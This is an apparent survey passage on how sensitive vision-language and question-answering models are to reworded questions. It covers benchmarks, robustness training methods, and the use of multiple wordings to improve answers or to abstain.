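UNITER-large, with ordinary fine-tuning and no rephrasings or second network, scored almost 13 points higher on CS(4) than the best cycle-trained model. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of text in UNITER's pretraining data. That is plausible, but UNITER also differs from BAN in design and size, and they didn't test the explanation separately.

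UNITER still lost accuracy when questions were reworded. UNITER-base scored 70.3% on the whole VQA v2.0 validation set. If it did about as well on the sampled originals, its accuracy on the rephrasings alone was about 62.6%, a drop of almost 8 points. The same estimate for UNITER-large is a drop of 6 to 7 points, compared with 9.3 for cycle-trained BAN. UNITER's true drops may be a little smaller, because the sampled originals were slightly harder than average for the 2019 models.

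### Training against noise

MANGO, the training method that Li and colleagues propose, adds noise to the vectors that represent the question's words and the image regions. A small network $g$ learns to produce the noise that disturbs the model most, while the model $f$ learns to resist it. Leaving out constants, training solves

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(f(x+\delta),y)+D(f(x+\delta),f(x))\,\big],\qquad \delta=g(\alpha),$$

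where $x$ is the image and question, $y$ the correct answer and $\alpha$ random noise. The loss $\ell$ penalises wrong answers, and $D$ penalises any difference between the model's answer probabilities with and without the noise. MANGO also inserts blank tokens into the questions at random, so that the model gets used to longer ones.

MANGO raised UNITER-base's accuracy by 1.24 points and UNITER-large's by 0.69. The term $D$, which rewards sameness, seems to matter most. Without it, UNITER-base reached only 65.01%, and its gain was about a third as large. CS(4) rose by 2.64 points for the base model, more than the accuracy gain alone would predict.

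Most of the improvement doesn't depend on changing the question, though. UNITER-base scored 65.51% when Li and colleagues disturbed only the image, and 65.80% when they disturbed the question too. MANGO therefore probably makes the model steadier in general and teaches it little about wording.

### When the test questions are in the training data

Li and colleagues also tested LXMERT, a pretrained model from 2019. Its accuracy on VQA-Rephrasings was 67.20%, 2.6 points above UNITER-base's, but it scored slightly lower than UNITER-base on ordinary VQA v2.0 test questions (72.31% compared with 72.70%). LXMERT had been pretrained on VQA v2.0's validation questions and their answers, including the questions that were reworded to make VQA-Rephrasings.

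Nie and colleagues had a similar problem. They pretrained models on VQA data but held out only about 10,000 COCO images. VQA-Rephrasings uses 40,504 COCO images, so questions about some 30,000 of them may have been in the training data. The overlap matters less for their purpose, which was to compare transformers with simpler networks that had the same pretraining. They found the gap between the two was no wider on VQA-Rephrasings and similar tests than on ordinary ones.

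Few, if any, VQA-Rephrasings scores have been published for later models such as BLIP-2, LLaVA and Qwen-VL, so the 2019 models can be compared directly only with models up to about 2021.

### GPT-3.5 as the question writer

For their 2024 benchmark, MM-R³, Chou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rephrase questions from two existing datasets. The OK-VQA questions are about photographs and require outside knowledge, and the InfographicsVQA questions are about charts and posters. The team used only questions of more than ten words and collected three rephrasings of each, 3,516 in total.

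Chou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and its answer, and requested three rephrased questions "to which the answer would be" that answer. A rephrasing can meet this requirement without keeping the original meaning. In the human check, 93% of a sample passed. Chou and colleagues also had another vision-language model, InternVL-26B, judge all the rephrasings, and it accepted 88%.

In one example, BLIP-2 gave three different reasons for something on a horse's hooves: "to protect them from splinters", "to protect the horse's legs" and "to make the hooves more visible". Only the last fits the reference answer, "to be visible".

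The table gives Chou and colleagues' results in percent. Accuracy is the share of answers that contain the reference answer. Consistency is the share of answer pairs that a sentence-similarity model scores above 0.7. The "repeated" columns come from asking a question four times in the same words.

| Model | Accuracy, repeated | Accuracy, rephrased | Consistency, repeated | Consistency, rephrased |
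|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (2023) | 30.3 | 25.1 | 100 | 48.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 (2023) | 40.1 | 30.4 | 58.6 | 36.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 40.0 | 31.0 | 100 | 48.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (2023) | 52.1 | 36.3 | 93.3 | 55.3 |
| MoE-LLaVA (2024) | 34.5 | 28.9 | 81.8 | 45.3 |
| BLIP-3 (2024) | 32.7 | 30.9 | 80.0 | 47.7 |
| Gemini (2023) | 47.5 | 39.4 | 86.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4V (2023) | 53.3 | 50.2 | 76.1 | 55.3 |
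| GPT-4o (2024) | 57.1 | 47.0 | 85.4 | 60.9 |

GPT-4o was the most consistent model, but when questions were reworded, about 39% of its answer pairs failed the similarity test. Random variation explains part of this, since 15% of its pairs failed even when the wording was identical. BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 ran without random sampling, so rewording caused all of their inconsistency.

Faulty rephrasings lower every model's score too. If 7% are faulty and the faults fall at random, about 14% of pairs contain at least one, or 23% using InternVL's figure of 12%. A perfect model might therefore reach only 77% to 86% consistency, still well above GPT-4o's 61%.

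On rephrased questions, the more accurate models also tend to be more consistent, with a rank correlation of about 0.78 across the nine models Chou and colleagues tested. GPT-4V is the clearest exception, ranking first in accuracy and fourth in consistency. Chou and colleagues emphasise that accuracy and consistency often diverge, which is true across their three tasks, but two of those tasks change the image.

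They also trained a small adapter to make BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 more consistent, leaving both models unchanged. The adapter takes the encoded image and question and adds a vector in front of them before the language model answers. Consistency rose by about 10 points for each model. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary OK-VQA questions fell slightly, from 58.0% to 57.1%. The 16,894 training examples came from the same GPT-3.5 prompt as the test, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would carry over to questions that people write.

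### Ten rephrasings per question

In a November 2025 paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues studied small changes to both questions and images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" Moving the picture two pixels to the left also changed the answer from "yes" to "no".

Their open models were Qwen2.5-VL in several sizes, InternVL3.5-8B (2025), Phi-3.5-Vision (2024) and LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023). For some experiments they added GPT-4o, in its May 2024 version, and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024). The questions came from four datasets:

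- NaturalBench has 7,600 samples and pairs each question with two images that call for different answers, so a model can't succeed by ignoring the picture.
- TextVQA asks about text that appears in photographs.
- DocVQA asks about documents.
- SeedBench covers a range of skills, including counting and spatial relations.

A language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the rephrasings. The prompt asked for ten unique variants that were "semantically equivalent" to the original. Unlike the prompt for MM-R³, it didn't include the answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues show examples of the rephrasings but describe no human check. They also had Qwen3-8B translate the questions into 11 languages.

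The published figures for rephrasing cover one model on one dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench. At least one of ten rephrasings changed the model's answer on 33% of questions. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also sensitive to harmless rephrasings, but their tables for those two models cover only changes to the image, so the evidence for this conclusion is missing.

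The next table compares accuracy on the questions whose answers stayed the same with the model's overall accuracy of 78.7%.

| Answer unchanged by | Share of questions | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 67% | 85% |
| Image changes | 71% | 88% |
| Translation | 61% | 87% |
| Rephrasing and image changes | 55% | 89% |
| All three | 43% | 91% |

If accuracy is 85% on 67% of the questions and 78.7% overall, it must be about 66% on the remaining third. An answer that stays the same across ten rephrasings is therefore more likely to be right than one that changes, but about one in seven of these stable answers was still wrong.

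Models change their answers more on questions that are hard for them, which partly explains the changes. A model's confidence has a correlation of 0.76 with the stability of its answers when the image changes, but only 0.28 when the question is rephrased. A confident answer may therefore still change when the question is reworded.

### Tests from 2026

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* contains the closest recent test to the red-rose examples. LLaVA-1.5 (2023), LLaVA-Next (2024) and InternVL2-8B (2024) were each tested on 100 images, with a color question worded eight ways. On average, the models gave the same answer to all eight wordings 81.7% of the time. The wordings came from fixed templates and ranged from "What color is the banana?" to "Identify the color of the banana." They clearly mean the same thing, so faulty rephrasings can't explain the changes in the answers.

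The pictures, though, showed objects in the wrong color, such as a blue banana, and the researchers recorded whether "blue" or "yellow" scored higher inside the model rather than using its written answer. Considering only two colors probably makes the models look more stable than they would if they could name any color. But the conflict between the picture and the object's usual color could make the answers easier to change.

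On average, a rewording produced the same answer as the standard wording 93.9% of the time. If changes occurred at random, all eight wordings would produce the same answer on only about 64% of images ($0.939^7$). They did so on 81.7%, so the changes were concentrated on a minority of images.

Larger models weren't always more consistent across wordings. With the standard wording, the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2 favored the color in the picture 87% of the time, compared with 58% for the 8-billion version. The larger model's rate fell to between 55% and 57% with "Can you tell me the color of the banana?" and "Describe the color of the banana in the image". Its average agreement across wordings was 80%, compared with 93% for Qwen2-VL-72B (2024).

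In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three models on reworded questions from HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions about misleading images. They asked GPT-4 for five versions of each question with the same intent but wording as different as possible. They reviewed a fifth of the versions by hand and replaced the 8% that changed the answer or were ambiguous.

The table compares two ways of training the models to reason. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer. RECAP gives extra credit to reasoning steps that lead up to moments when the model's attention returns to the image.

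| Model | Training | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Spread across rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | Ordinary | 62.8 | 62.2 | 2.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RECAP | 66.6 | 66.0 | 0.84 |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | Ordinary | 61.2 | 60.7 | 2.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | RECAP | 64.7 | 64.2 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (2024) | Ordinary | 59.3 | 58.8 | 2.92 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | RECAP | 63.4 | 62.9 | 0.97 |

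Rewording lowered average accuracy by only 0.5 or 0.6 points. The last column shows the standard deviation across the five versions, which RECAP cut by about two thirds. Kang and colleagues attribute this to their use of visual attention, which they describe as largely unaffected by wording. Shah and colleagues' 2019 attention maps sometimes shifted after a rephrasing, which is a reason to doubt that description. Kang and colleagues don't report how many answers changed, so flips in both directions may have cancelled out in the averages.

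*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (October 2026) shows this kind of cancelling in a test on pathology slides. Rephrasing changed 8% to 23% of the answers from four systems, but there was no detectable change in accuracy for any of them. Other parts of the prompt also had an effect. Adding a one-line persona significantly changed the accuracy of Qwen3-VL (2025). SlideChat (2024), the most stable of the four, changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence framing the question varied.

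Rephrasing can also raise one model's score and lower another's. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to rephrase questions about several views of a scene. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's overall score rose by 3%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell by 11%. A ranking of models may therefore depend partly on how the questions are worded.

### Low flip rates that don't mean robustness

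Two projects on chest X-rays show that a model can have a low flip rate without using the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan wrote 92,856 rephrasings of 26,850 questions and found that models given only the text, which answer based on what is usual, could have low flip rates. Some models that attended more to the diseased area were more sensitive to rephrasing.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports a flip rate of 14.6% for MedGemma-4B (2025) on 158 yes/no questions with known answers. When the researchers trained the model only for consistency, it learned to give the same answer to every question, like a baseline that always answers "yes". Adding a penalty for wrong answers prevented this, and the combined training cut the flip rate by 69.6%. Some of the improvement carried over to another dataset.

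### Why old and new numbers don't fit on one scale

In 2020, UNITER-large answered some wordings of a question correctly and others incorrectly for 24% of questions, and in 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer on 33% of questions. These figures do not show that models got worse.

One reason is that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had ten chances per question to change its answer, while UNITER had three. If Rosenfeld and colleagues had picked three of their ten rephrasings at random, they would have found changes on about 10% of questions if only one of the ten changed the answer on each affected question, and on the full 33% if all ten did. UNITER's 24% lies inside that range.

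Another difference between the two figures is that only Qwen's includes changes from one wrong answer to another. NaturalBench questions also have only a few possible answers, so two answers will often agree by chance, whereas a VQA model like UNITER chooses from thousands. In MM-R³, models write free text, and the result depends on the chosen similarity threshold.

The answer format also affects the accuracy drop. Rewording lowered the models' accuracy by less than a point on HallusionBench's yes/no questions, but it lowered GPT-4o's by 10 points in MM-R³, where the answers are open-ended. Similarly, in the 2019 results, BUTD's accuracy fell about twice as much on open-ended questions as on yes/no ones.

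The rephrasings differ too. People wrote the ones in VQA-Rephrasings, which are often longer and more conversational. Language models wrote most of the later ones, which may be closer to the kind of text that vision-language models trained on. Asking for wording that is as different as possible, as in Kang and colleagues' test, should produce harder rephrasings than asking only for equivalent questions.

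Running a current model on VQA-Rephrasings would solve most of these problems, but not the overlap with training data. Models are often trained on VQA v2.0 questions, and the rephrasings have been public since 2019. Memorising the original questions would raise a model's score on them and widen the gap to the rephrasings, while also training on the rephrasings would make the model look more robust than it is. LXMERT's lead over UNITER-base suggests that such effects can amount to a few points.

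### The trend

The strongest evidence of improvement is from 2019 to 2020, when the questions, rephrasings and measure stayed the same. CS(4) rose from 48% for the best cycle-trained model to 63% for UNITER-large with MANGO, and the share of questions with mixed results fell from 32% to 22%. Most of the improvement came from larger and better pretrained models, as it did on Gan and Ng's adversarial SQuAD questions.

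The comparisons within MM-R³ suggest the same for later models, since the commercial models were generally more accurate and more consistent than the open ones. All nine models came out within about two years, so the comparisons don't show how fast consistency improved. The InternVL2 results suggest that larger models aren't always more consistent.

Average accuracy has become a worse guide to how often rewording a question changes a model's answer. In 2019, rewording lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points, so the problem was visible in the scores. In the pathology test, rewording changed up to 23% of the answers but barely changed accuracy, because the errors it introduced and the errors it fixed roughly cancelled out. Someone who asks one question about one slide can still get a wrong answer because of how they worded it.

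These results may not apply to the strongest current models. Most of the detailed figures come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the newest model named in these tests is Qwen3-VL, from 2025. Public rephrasing results for the leading commercial models of 2026 are hard to find. Their higher accuracy alone should remove many flips, since a model that answers every wording correctly doesn't change its answer.

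## Can rephrasings reveal or repair a wrong answer?

Rewording a question can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse. People using a finished model can therefore ask a question in several wordings, then either try to get a better answer from the results or treat disagreement between the answers as a reason not to trust them. Both methods help somewhat, but neither helps when the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording.

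### Combining the answers to several wordings

Dong, Mallinson and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Paraphrase for Question Answering*, let every wording contribute to the answer. For a question $q$ with a set of rephrasings $H$, the probability of answer $a$ is

$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_{q'\in H\cup\{q\}}p(a\mid q')\,p(q'\mid q).$$

The first factor is the probability that the question-answering model gives to $a$ given wording $q'$. The second is the weight of that wording, which a small network computes by comparing $q'$ with $q$. The weights add up to 1.

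The two networks train together on questions and correct answers, without labels for which rephrasings are good, so a wording gets more weight if it tends to produce the right answer. For example, the model did poorly on the informal question "what team do shaq play 4". The rephrasing "what team do shaq play for" got a weight of 0.28, slightly more than the original's 0.27, and the next highest weight was 0.07.

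The table gives F1 scores on two sets of questions about facts in Freebase, a large database. The rephrasings came from the phrase database PPDB, rules based on WikiAnswers, and back-translation through German.

| Method | GraphQuestions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 15.9 | 48.5 |
| Rephrasings as extra training data | 16.3 | 48.7 |
| All wordings, equal weights | 16.1 | 48.8 |
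| Weights trained separately to recognise rephrasings | 18.4 | 49.6 |
| Weights trained to produce right answers | 20.4 | 50.7 |

Weighting all rephrasings equally hardly helped, probably because bad rephrasings counted as much as good ones. The gain from trained weights was twice as large on GraphQuestions, perhaps because crowd workers created that set by phrasing 500 database queries in many different ways.

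Equal weights did better in a later test on a small vision-language model with 2.2 billion parameters. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, gave the model eight altered versions of each image and prompt and averaged its next-word probabilities across them. The mean score on nine benchmarks rose from 43.8 to 47.9. About half of that gain came from two benchmarks on which the unaided model had scored zero, which suggests that its answers had been in the wrong format. The average gain on the other seven was 2.7 points, and some of that may come from altering the images rather than the prompts.

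### Training an agent to reword questions

In *Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017), a trained agent stands between the user and BiDAF, the reading comprehension model. The questions are clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and BiDAF looks for the answers in Google search results. The agent works in three steps:

1. A rewriting network produces 20 versions of the question.
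2. BiDAF answers each version.
3. A second network, the selector, picks one of the answers.

BiDAF itself doesn't change. The rewriting network starts as an English-to-English translation system, then trains by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the F1 score of BiDAF's answer, so it learns to write questions that BiDAF answers well.

| Method | Test F1 |
|---|---|
| Original question | 34.6 |
| Agent's single best rewrite | 36.8 |
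| 20 rewrites, answer with BiDAF's highest score | 40.2 |
| 20 rewrites from before reinforcement learning, trained selector | 42.9 |
| 20 rewrites, trained selector | 45.6 |

The full agent gained 11 points, but 8.3 of them did not require reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit therefore came from having 20 answers and a good way to choose between them. A perfect selector would have scored close to 58.

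A person would not accept most of the agent's questions as rephrasings. Of its top rewrites, 99.8% begin with "What is name". It turned a clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi into "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" The agent is exploiting BiDAF's sensitivity to wording rather than removing it. Buck and colleagues suggest that repeating a word makes BiDAF more likely to match it with the text.

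### How much could the best wording add?

Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2023), in *Rephrase, Augment, Reason*, tested BLIP-2 on rephrasings from an off-the-shelf program. They chose between BLIP-2's answers either by using the correct answer to pick the best wording or by taking the answer in which BLIP-2 was most confident. The last row of the table shows their own method, RepARe, which also chooses by confidence. A-OKVQA is a set of questions that need outside knowledge.

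| Questions and choice of answer | VQA v2.0 | A-OKVQA, open-ended | A-OKVQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 62.58 | 41.86 | 73.89 |
| Rephrasings, chosen with the correct answer | 70.99 | 46.66 | 79.91 |
| Rephrasings, chosen by confidence | 62.91 | 40.23 | 73.57 |
| RepARe, chosen by confidence | 66.43 | 44.87 | 77.20 |

The 70.99% is an upper bound because it depends on choosing with knowledge of the correct answer, which a real user doesn't have. Choosing this way keeps every change from a wrong answer to a right one and ignores every change in the other direction.

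It also rewards a model for having several tries. By default, Prasad and colleagues used five versions of each question, including the original. Five independent random guesses on a question with four options will include the right answer with probability $1-0.75^5$, or about 76%. MiniGPT-4, another model they tested, scored 41.66% on the multiple-choice questions with the original wording and 73.68% with the best wording. Even the higher score is slightly below the 76% expected from random guessing.

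The upper bound's 8.4-point gain means that rewording changed BLIP-2's answer to at least 8.4% of the VQA v2.0 questions, just as an accuracy drop sets a minimum flip rate.

Choosing by confidence captured almost none of this potential gain. With BLIP-2, it added 0.33 points on VQA v2.0 and lowered accuracy in the other two settings. With MiniGPT-4, it lowered accuracy in all three. It added several points in Buck and colleagues' experiments with BiDAF. BLIP-2's confidence may have been a poorer guide because the model had no training examples from these datasets, while BiDAF had trained on the same kind of question.

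RepARe did better by adding information to the question. The model first describes the picture and the objects that seem relevant, then writes new versions of the question that include those details. For example, "What color wetsuit is he wearing?" becomes "What color is the wetsuit of the person riding the wave on the surfboard?" A separate program discards versions that contradict the original.

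On VQA v2.0, RepARe raised BLIP-2's accuracy on number questions from 38.63% to 48.56%, but accuracy on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers barely changed (52.91% to 52.94%). Some of the improvement comes from hints in the new questions. When BLIP-2 answered without seeing the picture, RepARe's versions raised its accuracy from 32.84% to 40.53% on a development set. In 7 of 100 sampled cases, the new question contained a correct answer that was missing from the original. Prasad and colleagues reply that this is fair, since the model found those details itself. That is reasonable if the goal is accuracy, but because of the added details, RepARe's gains don't measure the effect of rewording alone.

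### Abstaining when the answers disagree

A system that can't find the right answer can still decline to give a wrong one. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, use disagreement between wordings to decide when a VQA model should abstain:

1. The VQA model answers the original question.
2. A small question generator receives the picture and that answer, and writes a question to match.
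3. The VQA model answers the new question.
4. After five such questions, the system counts how many answers match the first one. If too few do, it abstains.

Steps 1 to 3 resemble Shah and colleagues' cycle, used here to check a finished model. Their failure prediction needed the model's confidence or its encoding of the question. This method needs only the answers, so it could work with a closed model that users can reach only over the internet. Khan and Fu tested it on ALBEF, BLIP and BLIP-2, which are open, but treated them as closed. The method still worked when the generator was far smaller than the 11-billion-parameter BLIP-2.

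A system that can abstain must balance its error rate on the questions it answers against its coverage, the share of questions it answers. The table gives BLIP's coverage at fixed error rates when it answers questions in order of confidence, starting with the highest. AdVQA contains questions that people wrote to fool VQA models.

| Questions | Error rate | Coverage, all questions | Coverage, at least 3 of 5 agree | Coverage, all 5 agree |
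|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2.0 | 5% | 77% | 88% | 92% |
| OK-VQA | 20% | 25% | 37% | 44% |
| OK-VQA | 30% | 40% | 56% | 65% |
| AdVQA | 40% | 51% | 58% | 53% |

Answers that stay the same when the question is reworded are more often right, as Rosenfeld and colleagues also found. This pattern is weakest on AdVQA, where requiring all five answers to agree did little better than ignoring agreement.

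The last two columns cover only the questions that passed the agreement test, so these figures make the method look more useful than it is. About 40% of OK-VQA questions had five agreeing answers. At a 20% error rate, BLIP could answer 44% of those, or about 18% of the whole set. When questions were selected by confidence alone, it could answer 25% of the whole set at the same error rate.

Agreement is more useful when a closed model gives no confidence scores. BLIP gets about 52% of OK-VQA questions wrong. If it answered only when all five answers agreed, it would answer about 40% of the questions, with an error rate between 40% and 45%. Confidence scores, if available, would lower the error rate to 30% at the same coverage. Khan and Fu found that many low-confidence answers were consistent and some high-confidence answers were not, so a score combining the two might beat either one, but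 they tested only fixed cut-offs for agreement.

### Why imperfect rephrasings still work

Many of the generated questions aren't true rephrasings. For "What type of food are the people eating?", with the answer "big sandwich", the generator wrote "what is the little girl holding?" and "why are the people hungry?". Khan and Fu argue that a generated question only needs to have the same answer as the original, not the same meaning. The question about the girl may meet that requirement, but the one about hunger doesn't. Such questions add noise by making a reliable answer look unreliable.

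The generator's mistakes may sometimes help reveal a wrong answer. When Khan and Fu gave it a picture of surfers and the answer "unicorns", it generated "what animals are in the water?" A VQA model that had wrongly answered "unicorns" would probably give a different answer to this question, and the disagreement would expose the error.

It isn't clear how much better the method would work with good rephrasings. Khan and Fu took their VQA v2.0 questions from Shah and colleagues' sample but don't report using its human rephrasings for comparison.

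Abstention research now uses several related signals. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) includes among them how much answers change when the picture and the text are altered. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measures agreement between answers sampled repeatedly for the same question, which also requires no access to a model's probabilities.

### Training on one test question at a time

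Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, use disagreement to adjust the model itself. When a question arrives, the model answers $K$ wordings of it and then takes a few training steps to make those answers agree. The loss is

$$L=0.5\,L_{\text{agree}}+L_{\text{consensus}},$$

$$L_{\text{agree}}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_i,p_j)+\mathrm{CE}(p_j,p_i)\big],\qquad L_{\text{consensus}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,p_k).$$

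Here $p_k$ is the model's probability distribution over output words for wording $k$, and CE is cross-entropy. The program groups similar answers and takes the most common one from the largest group as the consensus answer $\hat y$. It updates only the model's last layer, for at most four steps, and keeps the step at which the answers agree most.

Neither part of the loss uses the correct answer. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.3 under another, with the rest going to "no". The agreement loss is 1.66. It falls to 0.65 if both probabilities of "yes" become 0.9 or if both become 0.1.

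The table gives results on the rephrased questions of MM-R³, the team's 2024 benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Consistency, before | Consistency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 48.6 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA-Next | 42.9 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 66.7 | 72.1 | 65.8 | 93.6 |

Consistency rose by 28 to 36 points and accuracy by 2 to 5. The large gain in consistency is unsurprising, because the method trains the model to agree on the same wordings that the test compares. A program that returned the consensus answer to every wording would be 100% consistent without any training. Chou and colleagues don't compare their method with this simple vote, so it isn't known whether the training steps add anything to it.

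Ordinary fine-tuning with correct answers made LLaVA-1.5 more accurate (42.6%) but less consistent (63.8%) than test-time training did. On OK-VQA questions in their original wording, test-time training raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy by 4.5 points and LLaVA-Next's by 1.4, but lowered LLaVA-1.5's by 1.1.

### The cost of extra queries

All these methods multiply the computation needed per question. Khan and Fu's check needs six answers from the VQA model instead of one, so it costs about six times as much if the provider charges per question. RepARe needs five answers, as well as a caption, an explanation and a description of each relevant object. Test-time training also has to compute weight updates, so it can't be used with a closed model.

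The delay can grow more slowly than the number of queries. Kaya and colleagues processed eight versions of each input in 2.99 seconds on average, compared with 1.43 seconds for one.

More wordings don't always help. With 15 versions of each question, RepARe's accuracy started to fall while the gap to its upper bound grew, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers with high confidence. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) studied nine ways of using extra computation on each answer. Small models that already performed well gained the most, sometimes matching large ones, but models lost focus when they got more computation than a question needed. The extra queries are easiest to justify where a wrong answer would have serious consequences and a person can take over when the system abstains.

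### Wrong in every wording

If a model answers every wording of a question incorrectly, choosing among its answers cannot repair the error. Li and colleagues' consensus scores for UNITER-large imply that it got all four wordings wrong for about 15% of the VQA-Rephrasings questions, and that these questions produced about 60% of its wrong answers. Disagreement could still reveal some of these errors, but only if the wrong answers differ.

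In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in language models that answer text questions. They asked each question 15 more times with random sampling, and called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If vision-language models follow this pattern, checking whether answers agree will catch a smaller share of their mistakes as the models get larger.

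Tan and colleagues then tested a detector based on the entropy of the answers' meanings. They measured the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where chance is 0.5. This probability was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The detector can do worse than chance because self-consistent errors have no variation, while some right answers have a little.

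Rewording a question changes the model's input, so it may expose some errors that repeating the same question misses. Tan and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

They used this to build a better detector, which also reads the internal values of a second model as it processes the first model's answer. For Llama3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The low overlap suggests that comparing two different models' answers would catch many errors that rewording can't, with only one extra query.
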